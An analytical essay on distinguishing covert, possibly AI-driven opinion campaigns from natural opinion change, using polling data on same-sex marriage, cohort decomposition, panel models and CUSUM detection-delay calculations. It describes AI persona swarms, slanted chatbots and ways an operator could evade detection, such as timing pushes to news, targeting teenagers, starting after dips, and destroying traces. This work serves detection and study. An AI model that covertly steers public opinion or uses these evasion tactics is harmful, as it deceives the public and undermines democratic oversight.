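# Distinguishing a slow coordinated opinion shift from natural opinion change

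## What has to be told apart, and why a poll trend cannot do it

Public opinion on most questions changes over time, and pollsters track it by asking new samples of a population the same question year after year. Opinion drift is a gradual change in a population's average answer to the same question. Its causes are usually visible: events, personal experience, open argument, and generational turnover, as older people die and younger people with other views enter the population. Organic change is drift of this kind, with no hidden actor steering it. In a covert coordinated shift, one actor, or several acting together, change opinion and hide their part in it. The distinction applies to small elites such as judges as well as to whole electorates. It has become more urgent now that growing numbers of people privately ask AI systems about health, law and money.

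### Two countries with the same polls

Imagine two countries, A and B, where a polling firm asks 1,000 adults every month whether they support a certain policy. Over six years, the share saying yes climbs from 40 to 52 per cent in both countries, with identical results every month. In A, a recession and a much-discussed court case changed some minds, and the rest of the rise came from older people, who mostly opposed the policy, dying and young people, who mostly favour it, reaching adulthood. In B, one organisation ran thousands of AI personas on social platforms and secretly paid for a slant in a popular chatbot, never pushing hard enough for anyone to remark on it.

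Someone who has only the chart cannot work out which country it came from. Write the support in month t as a sum:

support(t) = N(t) + C(t)

Here N(t) is the counterfactual, the support the policy would have had with no campaign, and C(t) is the support the campaign has added by time t. In A, N rises by 12 points and C stays at zero, while in B, N stays flat and C rises by 12. Because the poll measures only the sum of N and C, any other split that adds up to 12, such as seven points and five, would give the same chart.

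Better polling reduces sampling error but does not help separate N from C. Sampling error is the gap between the sample's answer and the whole population's answer that arises because respondents are chosen by chance. Its size depends on the number of respondents and on the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers around their average. For a yes-or-no question that divides a country evenly, the SD is 50 percentage points. In a poll of 1,000 people, dividing the SD by the square root of 1,000 gives about 1.6, and 95 per cent of such polls land within roughly twice that, or three points, of the truth. (The SD also serves as a unit for effects. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have an SD of 25, an influence of 0.1 SD moves the average by 2.5 points.) A poll of a million people would cut the three-point margin to a tenth of a point, which would give the sum of N and C almost exactly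 but not show how much each contributed.

The economist Charles Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguished statistical problems, which shrink as samples grow, from identification problems, which would remain even with a sample of unlimited size. Larger samples make the inferences a researcher can already draw more precise, but they don't permit new kinds of inference. When several models fit the data, researchers can choose between them only by using outside judgement or a new kind of data. Manski (2006) gives an example in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Someone who knows nothing of optics and sees a person and their mirror image move together cannot tell, however long they watch, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or some third thing moves both.

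The shape of the curve cannot separate N from C without an assumption about how N behaves. Turnover can produce a smooth slope just as a patient campaign can, and an operator can time the campaign's efforts to the news so that their effects look like responses to events. The argument that opinion in B moved "too fast" also depends on an assumption about N. Suppose an analyst concludes from the historical record that ordinary change on such questions runs between zero and 1.5 points a year. N can then rise by at most nine points over six years, so the campaign must account for at least three of the 12. If a colleague allows two points a year, N could account for all 12, and the range for C starts at zero. Both reason correctly from their assumptions. The stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Any limit on the speed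 of ordinary change has to be generous, since Americans' views on same-sex marriage moved quickly with no known covert cause.

A panel, a survey that questions the same people repeatedly, can partly narrow the explanations. It separates cohort replacement, the change that comes from older people dying and younger people taking their place, from change in the views of people who were there throughout. The panel would show mostly converts in B, and fewer converts and more cohort replacement in A. But a third country, where a war or a scandal had openly converted the same number of adults, would produce the same panel results as B. And if B's operator had concentrated on teenagers, much of the covert effect would look like cohort replacement.

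### Three questions instead of one

Asking whether a trend is "natural or manipulated" combines three questions that need different evidence. Did opinion move at all? If it did, did something outside ordinary debate move it? If so, was the cause a single concealed actor, or a coordinated group?

The first is about measurement, which involves more than sampling error. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes the beliefs community members hold from the answers they give in a survey, and warns that AI can make it harder to tell measuring opinion from manufacturing it. A rising poll trend may mean that respondents have changed their minds, or that some of the responses did not come from people.

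The second and third questions have different answers more often than the language of manipulation suggests. In simulations in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an AI editing tool with a slight lean shifted a population's average view, though the model included no campaigner. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) describe a similar route in ordinary advice in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. A chatbot's answers carry values from its training and its maker's design decisions, and users who take the answers as neutral may absorb those values without noticing. In either case, the answer to the second question would be yes and the answer to the third would be no. Even a firm yes to the second question does little to identify who is responsible. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* that a few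 very active AI agents and many moderately active ones can produce the same shift, so observers cannot tell from the shift alone how anyone produced it.

Coordinated opinion change can also be natural. Parties, unions, churches and charities routinely coordinate to persuade people. If a well-funded movement had campaigned for the policy in country A under its own name, its success would still count as natural change. Country B differs because the coordination there is concealed. People discount a message when they know who is paying for it, and they give weight to agreement among people who seem to have made up their minds separately. A thousand accounts run by one operator fake that agreement. A campaign can also be partly open and partly concealed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the tobacco industry's decades-long effort to influence state policy and cultural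 attitudes. In such an effort, branded advertisements are open persuasion, but any publicity that hides its sponsor is not.

For the same reason, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, want detection to rest on provenance and coordination rather than message content. This would also spare platforms from having to judge what is true. They concede that this is hard. Real grassroots movements also produce coordinated bursts of activity. Someone who openly uses an AI tool to overcome a language barrier is not part of a fraud, but their posts may resemble those of a machine-run account.

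### Who raised the worry

The idea that a civilisation might go wrong slowly predates chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 listed the gradual erosion of humanity's core values among existential risks, and to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning optimises for whatever is easy to measure.

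In *Persuasion Tools*, a post from November 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improved too, with a modest overall loss in society's ability to reason together. The full text, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, is labelled as speculation. The tools it describes include chatbots with millions of daily users, built first to hold attention and then retrained to promote an ideology or a government. Even small effects matter because a society slightly worse at noticing problems is also worse at noticing this one. Kokotajlo dated an AI takeover to the moment when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which might come well before anyone sees a takeover, and allowed that a gradual loss of control might already have begun. Kokotajlo gave only a 5 per cent chance that persuasion matters more than aligning AI itself.

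Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a more specific mechanism. Short messages from strangers barely move anyone. Political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Friends and spouses probably have far more influence, but their time is limited. An AI companion or assistant does not have that limit. After some months it might sway a user about as much as an opinionated partner does, while someone else controls the opinions it expresses. Barnes still judged the threat perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems that pursue power for themselves.

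*Gradual Disempowerment* extended the argument from persuasion to culture as a whole. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so ideas that ruined those people tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this check weakens once AI systems can write, spread and select cultural material themselves. Nobody has to plan the resulting drift, since companies and users following their own incentives are enough to produce it, and the paper acknowledges that there are often no external reference points for measuring it. This work mainly concerns the second question. Schroeder and colleagues address the third, describing swarms of AI agents with lasting identities that settle into online communities and shift the conversation there over long periods.

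It is an open question how much of this to believe. The best-known older case offers little support. Schroeder and colleagues report that in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI would remove, but that is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Country B does not depend on that assumption, because its operator needs only personas and chatbots of a kind that already exists. It is uncertain, though, whether these could shift a country's opinion by 12 points.

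### Why finding out late may be of little use

Lock-in is a state in which the effects of an influence persist after someone has found and removed it. If opinion instead returned to its earlier state once a campaign was exposed, a slow investigation would do little harm.

He and colleagues simulated how this could happen. They had 200 language models, each given a profile drawn from a real Reddit user, discuss abortion, then added 80 AI agents who argued against the majority. When the researchers withdrew the agents after 10 rounds, opinion moved most of the way back and ended one percentage point from where it would otherwise have been. Withdrawing them after 20 rounds left part of the shift in place. Withdrawing them after 30 rounds made no difference, and the opposing share stayed 5.5 points higher because the simulated people now reinforced the new view among themselves. The size of these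 effects is uncertain, because the simulated people are language models and the paper elsewhere reports a 12.5-point shift for the same topic with the same number of agents present throughout. The finding that later withdrawal leaves more of the shift in place is more reliable. It suggests that a platform that investigates after the agents have left could find none and mistake the outcome for organic consensus.

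Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use a stricter definition, the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and derive a condition for it. Picture one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The adviser learns from the users' beliefs and reports back a blend of them. Each user takes the report as independent evidence, although it already contains that user's own view, and so counts the same evidence twice. The adviser then learns from the inflated confidence, and round it goes. If λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the adviser, the loop feeds itself whenever

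(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

The group settles on the true value only at or below that threshold. Above it, no amount of evidence is enough, and in the paper's simulations the group converged on a false value with growing confidence. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 on each side exceed the threshold. According to the paper, fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion counteract this effect. In its data on real chatbot use, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new GPT versions came out but rose in other cases. A narrower range of concepts is also quite different from a belief that nobody can dislodge.

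A simpler reason to detect a hidden campaign early does not depend on a model. People whom the campaign has persuaded hold their new views sincerely, vote on them and teach them to their children. A government that set out to reverse those views would be running an influence campaign of its own. The measure that matters is therefore the detection delay, the time from the start of an influence to the first justified alarm. It can be long when polls are monthly and the influence is gentle.

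### Four kinds of further evidence

Since the chart alone cannot separate A from B, the difference has to come from somewhere else. There are four main places to look.

The simplest way to estimate the counterfactual is to use a known start date. If an analyst knows when an influence began, they can extend the earlier trend past that date to show what would have happened without the influence. This works for a product launch or an announced algorithm change, but it works badly for B, whose operator announced nothing and began gently. In any case, it can mislead if something else happened in the same month.

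An unexposed comparison group is better for telling a coordinated shift from natural change, because it lives through the same recessions and court cases. The simulation by He and colleagues had a perfect comparison group, because they could rerun it without the AI agents. On capitalism, the opposing share ended at 2 per cent without the agents and 35 per cent with them. Researchers can't rerun events in a real country, so they look for people whom the influence did not reach but who otherwise resemble those it did. Such people may be getting scarce. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether a human baseline free of AI influence still exists, and it can be hard even to establish who was exposed, because conversations with chatbots are mostly private.

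Some influences also leave a signature, a pattern that organic change would be unlikely to produce. For example, words that chatbots favour have spread into academic writing and podcasts, and these are easy to count. Opinions are poorer markers because people can reach the same opinion in many ways. Signatures also become harder to find once an operator knows that someone is looking for them. Older detectors relied on accounts copying one another, but a language model can word the same argument in many different ways.

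The last kind of evidence is traces left by the operator, such as accounts that post in sync, payments, server logs, and a chatbot's hidden instructions. Only these bear directly on the third question, and they can settle it even if the polls don't move. They are also the evidence an operator has most reason to destroy. An investigator in country A would find no such traces, and could not be sure whether there had been no campaign or someone had destroyed them.

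## Same-sex marriage in the United States: how fast opinion moves without covert influence

Supporting same-sex marriage in the United States went from a fringe position to the view of a large majority in about three decades. Scholars have studied the change closely, and nobody has found a concealed operator behind it. That does not prove there was none, but it makes the case a good test for any proposed sign of covert influence, because a sign that points to manipulation here would probably raise false alarms elsewhere.

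### The rise and the partial retreat

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed representative samples of American adults since 1972. In 1988 its interviewers first asked whether people agreed that "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another", and 11.8 per cent did. By 2022, 67.5 per cent did. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, puts the average increase at 1.67 percentage points a year.

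Gallup (2026) recorded 27 per cent support for legal recognition in 1996 and 71 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. Support then fell to 69 per cent, 68 per cent and, in May 2026, 65 per cent. The latest poll has a margin of error of four points, and the margin for the difference between two polls of that size is nearly six. The six-point fall since 2023 only just reaches that margin, but three declines in a row make chance a less likely explanation. Republicans account for most of the fall (Fortune, 2026). Their support was 55 per cent in Gallup's 2021 and 2022 polls and 37 per cent in 2026. Some of that drop may come from changes in who calls themselves a Republican, which the polls cannot rule out because each one samples different people.

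Answers to a related GSS question, on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong, have changed in a similar way. Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that opposition fell by almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990 and has risen a little since 2020.

### Separating replacement from conversion

Polls of fresh samples can show roughly how much of such a rise came from cohort replacement, as long as they record people's ages. The usual method, which the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh set out in 1989, fits a straight-line equation to everyone who answered the question in any year:

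support = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

The slope b compares people born in the same year whom interviewers questioned one year apart. The slope c compares people in the same survey who were born one year apart. Two multiplications then give the split:

within-cohort change = b × (years elapsed)

cohort replacement = c × (rise in the adult population's mean birth year)

Suppose the surveys span 20 years, b is 1 point and c is half a point. The mean birth year of adults rises by only 18 years, from 1950 to 1968, because the population is ageing. Within-cohort change is then 20 × 1 = 20 points and cohort replacement is 18 × 0.5 = 9 points, for a total of 29. If b were zero, support would still rise by 9 points without anyone changing their mind.

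Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this to the share of Americans who call same-sex relations "not wrong at all". They chose that question over the one on marriage because the GSS has included it since 1973. The table below gives their results in percentage points, and its last two columns divide each part by the length of the period.

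| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement | Within cohorts, per year | Replacement, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 | −0.26 | +0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 | +0.87 | +0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 | +1.31 | +0.51 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 | +0.60 | +0.39 |

Replacement raised acceptance throughout, by between a quarter and half a point a year. Within-cohort change at first lowered acceptance, then reversed and grew until it was raising acceptance more than twice as fast as replacement. Before 1991 the two nearly cancelled out, so the polls stayed flat while younger, more accepting generations entered a population whose existing members were becoming less accepting. Dawn Baunach's earlier decomposition of the marriage question itself, published in 2011 and covering 1988 to 2006, also found that within-cohort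 change mattered more than replacement.

The split is approximate because opinion did not move in straight lines, so the two parts do not add up exactly to the total. Both parts also include the effect of ageing, which no equation containing survey year and birth year can isolate, because age is the difference between them. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, advises using the linear version "with caution, if at all" and instead estimates a separate effect for each survey year and each group of birth years. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in the population's education, religious attendance and other characteristics, the replacement effect for the whole period shrank by 46 per cent, which suggests that much of the gap between generations reflects differences in such characteristics.

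Even a rough split between generational replacement and people changing their minds helps to interpret the recent fall in support. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78 per cent of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, against 52 per cent of those aged 55 and over, so replacement should still be raising the average. If it adds half a point a year, as it did for the question on same-sex relations, support would have risen by 1.5 points between 2023 and 2026 had nobody changed their mind. Support instead fell by six points, which implies a fall of about 7.5 points within cohorts.

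Generational replacement alone is a poor predictor of overall opinion. In 2023, Gallup's figure for people who find gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 to 64 per cent. Downey (2023), in an excerpt from *Probably Overthinking It*, relied on replacement to predict that the drop would reverse, with a substantially higher reading the next year. The figure stayed at 64 per cent for two more years and then fell to 62.

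### How unusual the case is

Establishing how fast opinion normally moves requires data on many questions besides same-sex marriage. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) measured how fast attitudes changed on 483 GSS questions, each asked at least three times over at least ten years. The median attitude moved 0.24 points a year, and 95 per cent moved less than 0.97 points a year. Attitudes to same-sex marriage moved 1.76 points a year, on the data then available. In the American National Election Studies, another long-running survey, the median for 187 attitudes was 0.27 points a year.

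An alarm set to go off when opinion moves faster than 0.97 points a year would flag about 24 of the 483 questions. Nearly all of those alarms would be false, unless covert campaigns have been far more common than anyone suspects.

Averages over decades also hide much faster bursts. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4 to 66.1 per cent between 1991 and 1993. Rosenfeld also cites polls in which the share naming civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 to 50 per cent during 1963 and was back below 20 per cent by 1965. Hout reports that 11 per cent of Americans thought military spending was too low as the Vietnam War wound down, compared with 60 per cent in 1980. These last two questions refer to circumstances that were changing, so quick swings are less surprising. Anyone using the historical record to set a maximum speed for natural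 opinion change would still have to decide whether to count them.

Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 40 per cent in May 2009 to 60 per cent in May 2015. The analyst of the two imaginary countries, who assumed that ordinary opinion moves at most 1.5 points a year, would have wrongly attributed at least 11 of those 20 points to a hidden campaign. Support rose unusually fast in those six years, but someone searching for manipulation would pick out such periods. The 12-point rise in countries A and B, which also took six years, is well within the range of shifts that have happened openly.

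A shared direction of change is no better a sign of coordination than speed is, because it was normal over this half-century for answers to dozens of separate questions to drift the same way. Hout followed 283 GSS variables, covering behaviour and identity as well as attitudes, that interviewers had asked about at least four times over 20 years or more. Every one of them changed by a statistically significant amount, between cohorts or within them. Hout called a trend liberal if it moved towards the answers that self-described liberals tend to give. The most recently born Americans were more liberal than the earliest-born on 60 per cent of the variables and more conservative on 5 per cent. Within cohorts, 48 per cent of the variables moved in a liberal direction over time and 11 per cent in a conservative one. Most of the rest had no political lean.

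Most of this change was slow. Birth year and survey year together explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in answers for the median variable, but 16 per cent for same-sex marriage, one of the five largest figures in the set. Differences between cohorts exceeded differences within them for 69 per cent of the variables. On abortion, however, *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* found minimal differences between generations and larger ones between survey years, so generational replacement explains little there. Because the balance varies by issue, an analyst has to estimate the baseline separately for each question.

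### The word that dropped out of the question

Rosenfeld's 1.76 rested on a mistake in the survey. In 2020 Jeremy Freese, one of the GSS's principal investigators, discovered that the marriage question had been missing the word "should" from 2006 until 2018, apparently by accident. For those 12 years interviewers had asked whether people agreed that homosexual couples "have the right to marry one another". The survey's documentation showed the original wording throughout, so a researcher who checked it would not have found the error.

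Leaving out the word shifts the question from what the law ought to be towards what it is. This mattered more as states legalised same-sex marriage, especially after the Supreme Court legalised it nationally in 2015. A firm opponent could answer "disagree" in 2006 and "agree" in 2016 without changing their mind, because by then couples had the right.

Rosenfeld's addendum shows how much the change in wording could matter. With both wordings mixed, support appeared to grow by 1.88 points a year up to 2018. Measured only with the version without "should", it grew by 2.68 points a year. With only the original wording, and the data extended to 2022, the rate is 1.67. The correction of 0.21 points a year is almost as large as the yearly movement of the median attitude, though some of it comes from the later end date. The corrected rate also relies on only four surveys, from 1988, 2004, 2021 and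 2022, because no others used the original wording.

When the GSS corrected the error by restoring the word, support appeared to fall from 67.6 per cent in 2018 to 64.4 per cent in 2021, as if a backlash had begun. The pandemic had also forced the survey to move from mainly face-to-face interviews to online and telephone ones, and Rosenfeld could not say how much of the drop came from each change.

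The questions asked just beforehand can also affect the result. In 2004 Gallup found 33 per cent support for same-sex marriage in early March, 42 per cent in early May and 32 per cent in July. Interviewers asked about other gay-rights issues first only in May. The May question also used "homosexuals" instead of "same-sex couples", but that probably did not raise support. When Gallup tried each term on half of a sample in 2006, support was 39 per cent with "homosexuals" and 42 per cent with "same-sex couples". The effect of the earlier questions also varied, since a poll in spring 2005 found 39 per cent support without them.

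A split sample of this kind is the best protection when pollsters know they are changing something. To catch an accidental change, analysts need to compare the words interviewers read out in each year. Like fake respondents, a wording error can create drift in the data when nobody's opinion has changed, so analysts should rule it out before looking for a real-world cause.

### Whether adults change their minds for good

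The decomposition estimates within-cohort change from surveys that each sample different people. Researchers need panel data, which follow the same people over time, to see whether individuals change and whether the change lasts. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used such data to compare two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer.

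Under active updating, an answer y at time t is the person's previous answer plus whatever has happened since, v:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Each change becomes the new starting point. Under settled dispositions, everyone has a fixed tendency U, formed earlier in life, and events disturb it only briefly:

y(t) = U + v(t)

Three interviews are enough to tell these apart. Take someone who answers 2 on a five-point scale and then, two years later, 4. Active updating predicts another 4 in the third interview, because the latest answer carries all the useful information. Settled dispositions predict 3, because both answers are equally good clues to a tendency that has not moved. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

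expected third answer = α + β × [φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)]

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and α is a constant shared by everyone. If φ is 0.5, the first two answers count equally and dispositions look settled. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence that at least some people made lasting changes.

They fitted the equation to 183 attitudes and behaviours in GSS panels from 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of these, about 40 per cent, and most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. Of those, 147 gave the new answer again in the third interview, compared with about 129 expected if all the changes had been noise or passing moods. The excess of 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the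 sample, is the evidence for lasting change, and φ for this question was higher than for three-quarters of the items. No item showed lasting change in more than 5 per cent of the sample.

Gay rights stood out because all six questions on the subject showed updating, and the marriage question showed the most in its group. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this, because leading Democrats and some Republicans endorsed same-sex marriage during those years. The marriage result needs some caution, since the panels ran entirely within the period when the question omitted the word "should". A respondent who switched to "agree" when the law changed, and stayed there, would look like someone whose opinion had changed. The other five questions did not have this problem.

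Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the same items again in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, treating each item in each panel as a separate test, 536 in all. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of the tests and updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. No gay-rights question was among them, which suggests that a test covering four years can miss a lot of real change.

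*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) drew on 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong evidence that adults change in lasting ways as they age, though the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. This can be reconciled with the findings from shorter panels, because a change too slow to show up over four years can add up over 20.

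Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge their test's most serious limitation for detecting covert influence. If something moves everyone's answers equally in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ is unaffected. Marijuana may be an example. Hout shows support for legalisation rising from 17 per cent in 1987 to 67 per cent in 2018, with large changes within cohorts, yet Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating and attributed the recent change mainly to cohort replacement. A fairly uniform shift among adults could explain the difference. A slight slant in a chatbot that most of the population used might have the same effect, and the test would then classify people's views as settled even as the average moved.

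Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, provide more direct evidence on marriage by asking the same 1,378 Americans an identical question in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Respondents chose between full marriage rights, civil unions only and no legal recognition. Between one interview and the next, 16 to 29 per cent of them changed their answer, mostly towards greater support. Older and younger people moved by similar amounts, as did men and women, Southerners and others, and people with and without college degrees. The change had well-documented open causes, although a shift this uniform could look like the work of some central influence.

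Lee and Mutz tested three of those causes by comparing each person with the same person at an earlier date, which removes the effect of any fixed trait. Getting to know someone gay or lesbian, becoming less religious and getting more education all contributed to greater support. Their equation also includes a term for each round of interviews, which captures anything that affected the whole country at once. That term would combine the effect of a covert national campaign with the effects of court rulings, television and presidential speeches. The study can therefore show that ordinary causes produced some of the shift, but not that they produced all of it.

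### What suspicion can rest on

Cohort replacement is the most predictable part of a trend. Demographers know roughly how many people will die and come of age over the next few years, and earlier surveys show how much the generations differ in opinion. An analyst can subtract the expected change and study the remainder, which is lasting change among people who were adults throughout. The remainder is small for most questions, so a large one needs explaining. How long it takes to stand out from sampling error is a separate problem, called detection delay.

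The subtraction would also remove any covert influence on teenagers, because it appears in the polls as cohort replacement. That gap is serious if most views settle before age 18, when people become eligible for the GSS. Among adults, too, updating on some questions disappears after age 30. A partial safeguard is to check whether each new group of 18-year-olds differs from the last by more than the established trend between generations would predict. But a break in that trend would show only that something had changed for young people, which could have many causes.

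Same-sex marriage is also a reason for caution about treating the change left after subtracting generational replacement as suspicious, because adults can change their minds without covert influence. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose 26.6 points between 2002 and 2018, and Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that 21 of those points came from change within cohorts. Rosenfeld's 2017 paper offers two main explanations, both of them public. Political leaders had been almost uniformly hostile to gay rights until Bill Clinton campaigned on them in 1992, and attitudes in every generation turned at about that time. Over the following years, many gay men and lesbians came out to people who already knew them. In surveys cited by Lee and Mutz, the share of Americans who knew someone gay or lesbian rose from 61 per cent in 1993 to 87 per cent in 2013.

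Experts' failure to predict a change in opinion also doesn't help show whether it was coordinated. As late as 2008, supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and several scholars thought that pressing for it would do more harm than good. Same-sex marriage became legal nationwide in 2015.

Organised groups also worked for the change. Freedom to Marry, founded by the lawyer Evan Wolfson, campaigned for same-sex marriage under its own name, and the wider movement put committed couples in front of the public to replace an older image of gay people as abnormal. The Republican Party, the Catholic and Mormon churches and Christian groups such as Focus on the Family opposed it, and for years their side had far more money. An investigator who treated a plan, a budget and a tested message as signs of covert influence would have found all three on both sides.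 But unlike the operator in country B, these groups worked openly, and Rosenfeld could use published data on charities to compare the two sides' revenues back to 1989.

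## A constructed example: how long monthly polls take to reveal a steady push

Once an analyst has subtracted generational replacement from a trend, the time needed to detect a campaign depends largely on how soon the remaining change stands out from noise. Country B has monthly polls of 1,000 people and no natural trend, and the hidden campaign there added an average of two points a year, or one sixth of a point a month. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured a covert campaign of this kind.

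### With sampling error only

In the simplest case, the campaign is the only thing moving opinion, and the polls have only sampling error, with a standard error of 1.58 points each. The analyst draws the best-fitting straight line through T monthly polls, and the standard error of its slope is

1.58 × √(12 / (T(T² − 1))) points a month

The standard error shrinks quickly, because each extra month adds a poll and lengthens the line. After 12 months it is 0.13 points a month, so the push of 0.17 points a month is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. After 24 months the push is 3.6 standard errors.

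The push reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously, after 17 months. At that point the analyst has only about an even chance of noticing it, because the estimated slope is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The chance rises to four in five after 21 months. With 4,000 respondents a month, the push would reach two standard errors sooner, after 11 months.

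### When opinion also wanders

Opinion also moves in small, irregular steps as news comes and goes. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) describes voters' preferences as a random walk that analysts see only through noisy polls. In a random walk, each period's value is the previous one plus a random step. Some steps cancel each other out, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time.

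Suppose the typical natural step is half a point a month. After T months, opinion has typically wandered 0.5 × √T points from where it began, while the campaign has moved it T/6 points. The push therefore equals √T/3 standard errors, even if every poll is perfect. It reaches two standard errors only after 36 months, when the campaign has moved opinion by six points.

The wait would be 36 months even with perfect polls, because larger samples measure opinion's natural wandering more exactly but do not reduce it. Polling weekly would not shorten the wait either, since with perfect polls the average change per month depends only on the first and last readings. The sampling error of a 1,000-person poll lengthens the wait to about 41 months, and quadrupling the sample shortens it by only about three months.

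The general rule, for perfect polls, is

months to reach two standard errors = (2 × monthly wander / monthly push)²

Doubling the wander to one point a month would lengthen the wait to 12 years. A slower push also moves opinion further before it shows up in the polls. With the original wander of half a point a month, a push of four points a year stands out after nine months, when it has moved opinion by three points. A push of one point a year takes 12 years to stand out, and by then it has moved opinion by 12 points.

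The results depend heavily on the assumption that opinion wanders by half a point a month, which seems reasonable for a typical question. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (2024) separates real opinion change from polling noise in polls from the last 20 days of an election, assuming that real opinion is correlated from day to day and noise is not. The polls varied by about 1.4 points, mostly from noise, and opinion itself varied by about 0.5. That 0.5 is a spread over less than three weeks, not a monthly step, and the end of a campaign is not an ordinary month. Over longer periods, a question that wandered by half a point a month would have a median drift of about 0.26 points a year over 20 years, close to the median of 0.24 that Rosenfeld found in the GSS. If opinion tends to return to an old level instead of wandering freely, though, the longest waits are overestimated.

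### An alarm that runs every month

The 36 months also assume that the analyst knows when the campaign began. A monitor that does not know needs a rule it can apply every month. The best-known one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score:

new score = old score + (push / wander²) × (this month's change − push / 2)

With the numbers above, the monitor subtracts 0.083 from the month's change in support, multiplies the result by 0.67, and adds that to the score. If the total is below zero, the score resets to zero. A rise of 0.6 points takes the score from zero to 0.34, a fall of 0.2 brings it down to 0.16, and a rise of 0.5 lifts it to 0.43. Each month's contribution is the logarithm of how likely the change would be with the push divided by how likely it would be without it. A single month provides almost no evidence, but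 a steady push makes small positive contributions more common, and they add up. Resetting to zero prevents a long run of falling support from building up a deficit that a later campaign would have to overcome before the score could rise above zero.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. A high threshold makes false alarms rarer and real ones later. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives formulas for both, which treat opinion as continuously observed and so are approximate for monthly readings. If r is the monthly push divided by the monthly wander, here 1/3, then

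mean time to a false alarm = (2/r²) × (e^h − h − 1) months

mean delay = (2/r²) × (e^−h + h − 1) months

Allowing one false alarm in ten years gives a threshold of about 2.3 and a mean delay of about 25 months. The delay is shorter than 36 months only because the rule allows more false alarms. With no campaign, the chance of a false alarm in any three-year period would be roughly one in four.

Investigators who do not know which issue a campaign has chosen must monitor many poll questions, and each adds false alarms. If each of 100 questions produced one false alarm every ten years, investigators would face ten a year. To keep the total to one every ten years, each question can produce only one every 1,000 years. The table shows how much this stricter limit delays detection if opinion on each question changes independently of the others.

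| Questions monitored | Threshold h | Mean delay in months | Points moved by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 59 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 99 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 141 | 23 |

With 100 questions, the monitor takes more than eight years to detect a campaign that moved opinion by 12 points in six years. The alarm would come after the campaign had ended, and it might not come at all.

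A better way of adding up the same monthly readings would not remove this delay. Statisticians have proved that, for independent observations, CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. Moustakides argues that this measure, which can look overly pessimistic, is the right one when the observations may influence when the change begins. That fits a covert campaign, since an operator can read the same polls and start just after support has dipped, when the monitor's score is at zero.

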